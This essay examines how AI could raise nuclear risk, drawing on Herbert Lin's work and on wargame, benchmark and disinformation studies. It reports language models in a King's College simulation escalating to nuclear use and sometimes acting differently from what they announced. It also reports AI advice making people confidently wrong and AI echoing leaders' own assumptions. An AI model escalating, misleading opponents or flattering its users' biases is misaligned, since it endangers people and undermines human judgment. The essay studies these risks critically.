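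Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, ran the King's College London simulation that Singer cites. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew this had happened.

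At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. No model made a concession. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 there twice from less extreme choices.

The 95% figure has caused some confusion. A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses it in the headline for signalling, which includes alerts and threats. The paper reports the same figure for two results: both sides signalled in 95% of games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95%. Both are shares of games, not decisions. The average game had about 31 decisions across both sides. If each had carried an independent 9% chance of nuclear use, about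 95% of games would have included it.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. The lack of concessions may therefore reflect the rules as much as the models. No people played, so there is no way to compare the models with human leaders under the same rules. Newer versions have replaced all three models, as Payne expected, and the percentages may not hold for the newer versions.

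The forecasts are more relevant to Peters's proposal. In games without a deadline, the models often predicted their opponents' actions well. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of those games, but it used them in every game with a deadline. In two of the deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. A model of a Chinese leader based on past behavior could fail in the same way if that leader faced a defeat unlike any before.

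A larger study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. No model chose nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. The models made single decisions with no score to win, which probably explains much of the difference from Payne's games.

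Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. The researchers asked for recommendations, not predictions, but a planner should worry about advice that might change the next time the model is asked. Asking a model a thousand times and reporting the spread of answers would not solve this, because the spread would measure how much the model's answers vary, not what China would do.

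Lin's conditions would allow a version of Peters's idea. Planners could use a model in peacetime to list enemy reactions they had not thought of, and then examine each one themselves. A good suggestion is useful even if nobody knows how likely that reaction is. But Peters also wants the tool for "moments of the most acute crisis," when planners would have the least time to examine its suggestions.

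### Controlling who gets near the weapons

Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control, for example over access to nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program decides who may work with nuclear weapons and command systems, and it can disqualify people for crimes, money troubles, drug misuse or security violations. It must evaluate staff continuously, considering new information as it arrives instead of at fixed intervals. Because there is so much information, Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying items for people to review.

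Lin also suggests that AI could help confirm that a person at the door is who they claim to be, for example by the way they walk. In his 2026 article, he describes a security system trained on human gait and movement that a squad of Marines evaded by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree and doing somersaults. This is less damaging to his proposal than it sounds, because that system had to detect intruders, whereas a lock can stay closed to anyone it does not recognize. But the lock might also keep out a crew member with an injured knee when a valid order comes, which is another case of the always/never dilemma.

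### Why the missiles matter as much as the software

Lin wants governments to assess AI together with their nuclear posture, because the same warning software can be much more dangerous in one country than in another. AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, or it might produce more false signs of attack. The harm from a false sign depends on the country's weapons.

A country with silo-based missiles may plan to launch on warning, in which case a false alarm forces its leader to decide within minutes, whereas a country whose forces can survive an attack can wait to see whether any warheads arrive. Getting rid of silo-based missiles would therefore give warning software two of the conditions it lacks, time for review and a ground truth, without a change to its code. In his 2025 article, Lin treats this as an illustration and declines to say whether the United States should do it.

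A country that gave up its silos would depend more on its submarines, but Lin's own example of how an enemy's AI could upset the nuclear balance is about submarines.

### Can states verify limits on military AI?

Missile submarines survive a surprise attack because the enemy cannot find them. Lin worries that AI combined with advanced sensors could locate them, which would make a disarming first strike more tempting. Each side would fear the other having this capability, so both would have to give it up. He thinks they are very unlikely to reach an acceptable agreement, because neither could check that the other was complying.

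Lin argues that in past nuclear arms control, countries could generally see each other's weapons. Satellites photographed silos and submarines under construction and observed missile tests. AI development happens out of view, mostly in civilian companies. Inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running, and a state determined to cheat could disguise that code. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be fundamentally unverifiable. It would also require states to give up useful civilian and military tools.

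*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports Lin on one point: nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but no one has a comparable way to detect harmful behavior in an AI system before it happens.

Baker (2023), whom Lin cites for his point about closed doors, is more hopeful than Lin. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, he argues that with enough preparation, verifying agreements on training AI with thousands of specialized chips would pose no worse problems than nuclear inspectors have already handled. The chips could keep a log of their activity that shows any tampering, and inspectors could visit data centers to check the chips. He roughly estimates that these inspections would cost about as much as those that countries accept for nuclear energy, or less.

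Baker's history also shows that Lin makes nuclear verification sound too easy. Inspectors have long worked inside nuclear plants, measuring material and standing near secret equipment. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, they could count the warheads on a missile under soft covers that hid the design. The strongest inspection systems have no known major failures, but weaker ones came first. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to facilities that inspectors were visiting, and it was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave inspectors more power. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that states can strengthen quickly.

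Later work has made the proposal more detailed without showing that it works. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
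- ordinary spying

States could use the last three fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work. A cheat could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

That limit matters for Lin's example, because a navy might train a model to pick out submarines from sonar data with far fewer chips, on its own computers, and no one proposes to inspect every military computer. The navy could also adapt a large model that a company had trained in compliance with a treaty. Lin therefore seems to be right about submarine hunting and other narrow military uses. But his claim that no agreement on military AI could ever be verified goes too far, because states might one day verify rules about the largest training projects, including those that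 produce models for military use.

States can also make promises that nobody can verify, as Biden and Xi did in 2024. Lin calls such statements useful but does not think a country should rely on them for its safety. There may be another option for submarines, though Lin does not discuss it. AI cannot find a submarine without data, which come from ships, aircraft and underwater sensors. States could agree to keep some of these out of the waters where missile submarines patrol. Ships and aircraft are much easier to monitor than code, though seabed sensors are not. Navies would probably object, because they need the same equipment to hunt submarines that threaten their own ships in a conventional war.

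## False information and the leaders who must decide

Lin thinks the videos, posts and news reports that leaders see during a crisis could push a leader toward nuclear war even if every warning system worked perfectly. He has been writing about this material since before ChatGPT existed. A treaty on military AI would not cover it.

He calls the hostile use of such material cyber-enabled information warfare. In *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Cybersecurity*, Lin and the political scientist Jackie Kerr describe it as the deliberate use of computers and networks to spread information, true or false, to confuse or mislead an adversary and influence its decisions. It appeals to states that cannot match the United States in conventional war.

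A hacker who cuts a weapon off from GPS or alters a bank's records stops a machine from working as its owners intended. Information warfare targets people's minds, usually through machines that are working normally. A social media platform that spreads an enemy's video is doing what its engineers built it to do, so there is no flaw to patch. States can combine hacking and information warfare, for example by stealing a politician's emails and publishing the embarrassing ones.

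Leaders and the public learn what is happening from an information ecosystem of media, platforms, official channels and intelligence sources. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, a March 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lin defines corruption of this ecosystem to include false content, true but misleading content, and content that inflames or distracts people. A genuine photograph of missile launchers leaving their base, for example, can mislead if nobody mentions that they leave every month for training. Lin is right that accurate information can cause a bad decision, but his broad definition makes the theory hard to test, because someone could find a misleading or provocative post before almost any bad decision.

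### Why leaders may not feel the difference between thousands and millions

In an earlier *Bulletin* essay, Lin (2019) argued that a corrupted information ecosystem worsens the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change, and that information warfare is also "an existential threat in its own right." He feared a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic government.

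According to GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, the essay argues that faster and more plentiful information encourages people to react quickly and angrily rather than reflect. Propagandists can also sift personal data to find the people most likely to believe them. Lin wanted better ways to detect such campaigns, disrupt them and help people resist them. GZERO's writer raises an objection that could also apply to presidents: people often want false stories that suit them, and teaching them to recognize a fake will not make them care whether a story is true.

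Lin then examined how quick reactions affect nuclear decisions. He told Jonathan Movroydis in a Hoover interview that most writing on nuclear deterrence dates from the 1980s and assumes that leaders are rational. He and Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, challenge that assumption in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020). They distinguish fast thinking, which relies on intuition, from slow thinking, which relies on analysis.

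People judge large numbers poorly when they think fast. If every life has equal value, saving two million people should matter twenty times as much as saving 100,000. But feelings rise steeply with the first life at risk and then flatten out, which psychologists call psychic numbing. Leaders may also fall into the prominence effect, in which people with conflicting goals concentrate on the one that is easiest to defend. In war that goal is usually national security, and leaders may hardly think about the deaths of foreign civilians.

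During the Cold War, for example, the expected death toll from carrying out the US nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. The military analyst Daniel Ellsberg reported that nobody had decided so many more people needed to die. Planners had simply assumed that hydrogen bombs would replace atomic bombs against much the same targets.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner and spare American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6% in a separate group told it would kill two million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for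 the deadlier one fell to 5.1%. But support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

The participants were not presidents and had no advisers, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a leader would choose. The comparison changed participants' answers without any false information, and this effect is more worrying because military staff do give presidents a list of options.

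The results also count against Lin's argument that people should make nuclear decisions because they are capable of compassion. By his own account, compassion fades when the deaths run into the millions. He could reply that a numbed person can still be reminded of what the numbers mean. In their 2020 chapter, he and Slovic suggest assigning a senior adviser to describe the human consequences and requiring a second official to agree to a launch. They consider time pressure the biggest distortion and blame it mainly on launch on warning, which Lin wanted to end in his 2021 book.

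### The Cuban Missile Crisis with Twitter

Lin has returned several times, including in that book, to a thought experiment about the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he had days to deliberate before he told the public. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the same crisis with social media, citing a 2018 lecture by the political scientist Scott Sagan.

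In this version of the Cuban missile crisis, private investigators find the missiles in commercial satellite images on October 12, four days before Kennedy actually learned of them. Foreign propagandists cast doubt on the pictures, which alarm millions of people. Kennedy rejects the military's advice to invade, and angry Pentagon officials leak the invasion plan to force him to change his mind. When the Soviets shoot down an American spy plane, the news spreads within the hour. Kennedy might then have been unable to choose which of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters to answer, a choice that helped end the real crisis.

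Most of the damage in this story comes from true information about the missiles, the invasion plan and the lost plane. The example therefore supports Lin's broad definition of corruption, but it has little to do with deepfakes. It also leaves out how Khrushchev might have adapted. With commercial satellites watching Cuba, he could not have expected to install the missiles in secret and might never have tried.

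The scenario also assumes that public pressure would push Kennedy toward war. Jablanski and colleagues cite data showing that people strongly disapprove of inaction after a provocation, though a frightened public might also demand a deal. They concede that the psychological findings are only suggestive evidence of how social media affects public opinion, and that propaganda may harden existing views more than it changes minds.

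India and Pakistan had a real crisis of this kind in May 2025. AI-made satellite images and fabricated footage of strikes filled social media, along with a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, according to the *Bulletin*'s *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (2025). People debunked the fakes, and neither country used nuclear weapons. That is mildly reassuring, but we can't tell from one crisis that ended safely how much danger the clip added.

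### What language models add

Lin's March 2026 article extends the argument to language models, which can produce enormous volumes of new text and, increasingly, images and video. They take far less skill to use than older methods, so many more groups can use them. Lin argues that fabricated eyewitness accounts, false intelligence feeds and manipulated satellite data would overload analysts, leave less time for decisions and exploit human biases.

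Lin's three hypothetical scenarios concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe, according to a March 2026 *Bulletin* newsletter. The editor, Dan Drollette, writes in his introduction to the issue that AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear states use to show one another their intentions.

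Convincing fakes can overload the people who check reports. Suppose a team can check 100 reports an hour and receives 80 genuine ones. If 400 fakes join the same queue, the team can check only about a fifth of the total, so roughly four out of five genuine reports go unread. This happens only if the fakes and the genuine reports share a queue. A team that checked its own satellites' reports first would still get through them, but it would neglect public sources that might hold something important.

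A fake video can use up minutes that officials need for checking other things, and it can make the public demand an answer before the government has one, but it cannot make a missile arrive sooner. In a crisis that lasts days, like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, leaders would lose time mostly to political pressure, which they could resist. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning will probably not be looking at social media, though hostile posts from the previous week may affect how believable the warning seems.

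The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that bias could mislead leaders even without an enemy's involvement, because AI may repeat their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis." A president who already expected an attack could then mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation.

### Whether a fake can reach and persuade a president

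Convincing fakes are now easy to make and spread. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports an experiment in which people could not reliably tell AI-made images, audio and video from real ones. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, social media filled with false footage of explosions in Tel Aviv and strikes on American warships, according to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*. Some of this footage was taken from older wars and video games rather than made with AI.

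Official government accounts now openly share false content too, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian government, published a satellite image supposedly showing a destroyed American radar in Qatar. The image was an altered Google Earth picture.

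Analysts identified another fake image because its coordinates made no sense, and the news agency AFP found an invisible Google watermark in one of the fakes, according to an AFP story carried by Channels TV. A careful forger would correct the coordinates and use software that adds no watermark.

The US military could call its base in Qatar to find out whether the radar there was still standing, so it did not need a watermark. Unlike the public, intelligence services know which of their own sensors took a picture and who has handled it since, and they can compare it with intercepted messages and reports from agents. A planted image has to pass all of these checks. Lin claims that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments and crisis briefings than traditional intelligence. That therefore seems too strong for anything a satellite can check, but it is more plausible for a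 recording of a private conversation, because satellites cannot show what a foreign leader intends.

The safeguards also fail when a false report fits what officials already believe. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main source was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose invented story reached the highest level of government without the help of AI.

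Research on persuasion gives Lin some support. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

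This matters directly for false alarms, when the most useful thing an analyst can tell a president may be "I don't know." The experiments measure the harm when AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite several studies in which language models were exceptionally persuasive, even when conveying misinformation. But a president, unlike ordinary participants answering questions in a study, has staff who can object.

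Evidence about military officials is much thinner. GovConWire describes an experiment in which a company put deepfakes into realistic war scenarios and found that even experienced planners were susceptible. This is weak evidence because the company ran the experiment itself.

The false information may also come from a government's own AI, through a channel that officials trust. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger that arose between two nuclear powers.

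### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

The closest real case to Lin's scenarios began on October 23, 2022, when Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost finished a "dirty bomb," a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Russia's defense minister phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts that day to repeat the claim. The United States, Britain and France quickly called it "transparently false," according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*. President Putin repeated the claim on October 26, the day he oversaw an annual nuclear exercise. The warnings of an imminent attack stopped abruptly after October 28. Bunn (2022) later debunked them in detail in *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*.

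The Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the *Bulletin*'s summary of her 2026 article. By Drollette's account, she argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance, and that he aimed to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. Clark (2022) also judged at the time, in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, that Russia probably wanted to intimidate NATO and pressure Ukraine into concessions.

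CSIS is less sure and finds the idea of a veiled threat comparatively weak, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of Russian nuclear forces. The evidence better fits two other explanations, that Russia was preparing to use a nuclear weapon or that its leaders sincerely believed the story. An account by Jablanski and colleagues makes sincere belief more plausible. They describe Russian arms control negotiators who came to believe their own side's false stories about American missile defenses in Poland and Romania.

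Western leaders did not believe the claim, but they feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to escalate. President Biden admitted that he did not know whether it was. A false story can therefore raise the risk of nuclear war without deceiving its audience, which supports Lin's concern about signals between nuclear states. The episode does little to support his concern about overloaded analysts, and AI was hardly essential to a campaign that relied so heavily on phone calls and speeches by senior officials. The United States responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy. CSIS approves, because putting forces on alert could have confirmed Russia's fears if those fears were real.

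### Is "existential threat" the right term?

An existential threat usually means one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin civilization. An information dystopia would be terrible for democracies, but people lived without democracy for most of history, and several countries have recovered from decades of official lies. To be existential in its own right, information warfare would have to do irreversible damage. The fakes of the Iran war and the claims of 2022 are far from being evidence that it could.

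Lin's other claim, that corrupted information multiplies the danger of nuclear war, is much easier to defend. Even a small increase in the chance of such a war would matter a great deal, and the chance could rise even if most fakes failed. However, nobody has measured this increase. Lin's 2026 wording, "a significant possibility of elevating nuclear escalation risks," is more cautious than his 2019 wording.

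*Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, a 2024 study published on a US Defense Department website, predicts that deepfakes, fake news and propaganda will matter less than people first assumed. It identifies synthetic data and AI-made content aimed at computer infrastructure as greater concerns. If it is right, a false video on a president's phone is less dangerous than false data in the systems analysts use to prepare the president's briefing.
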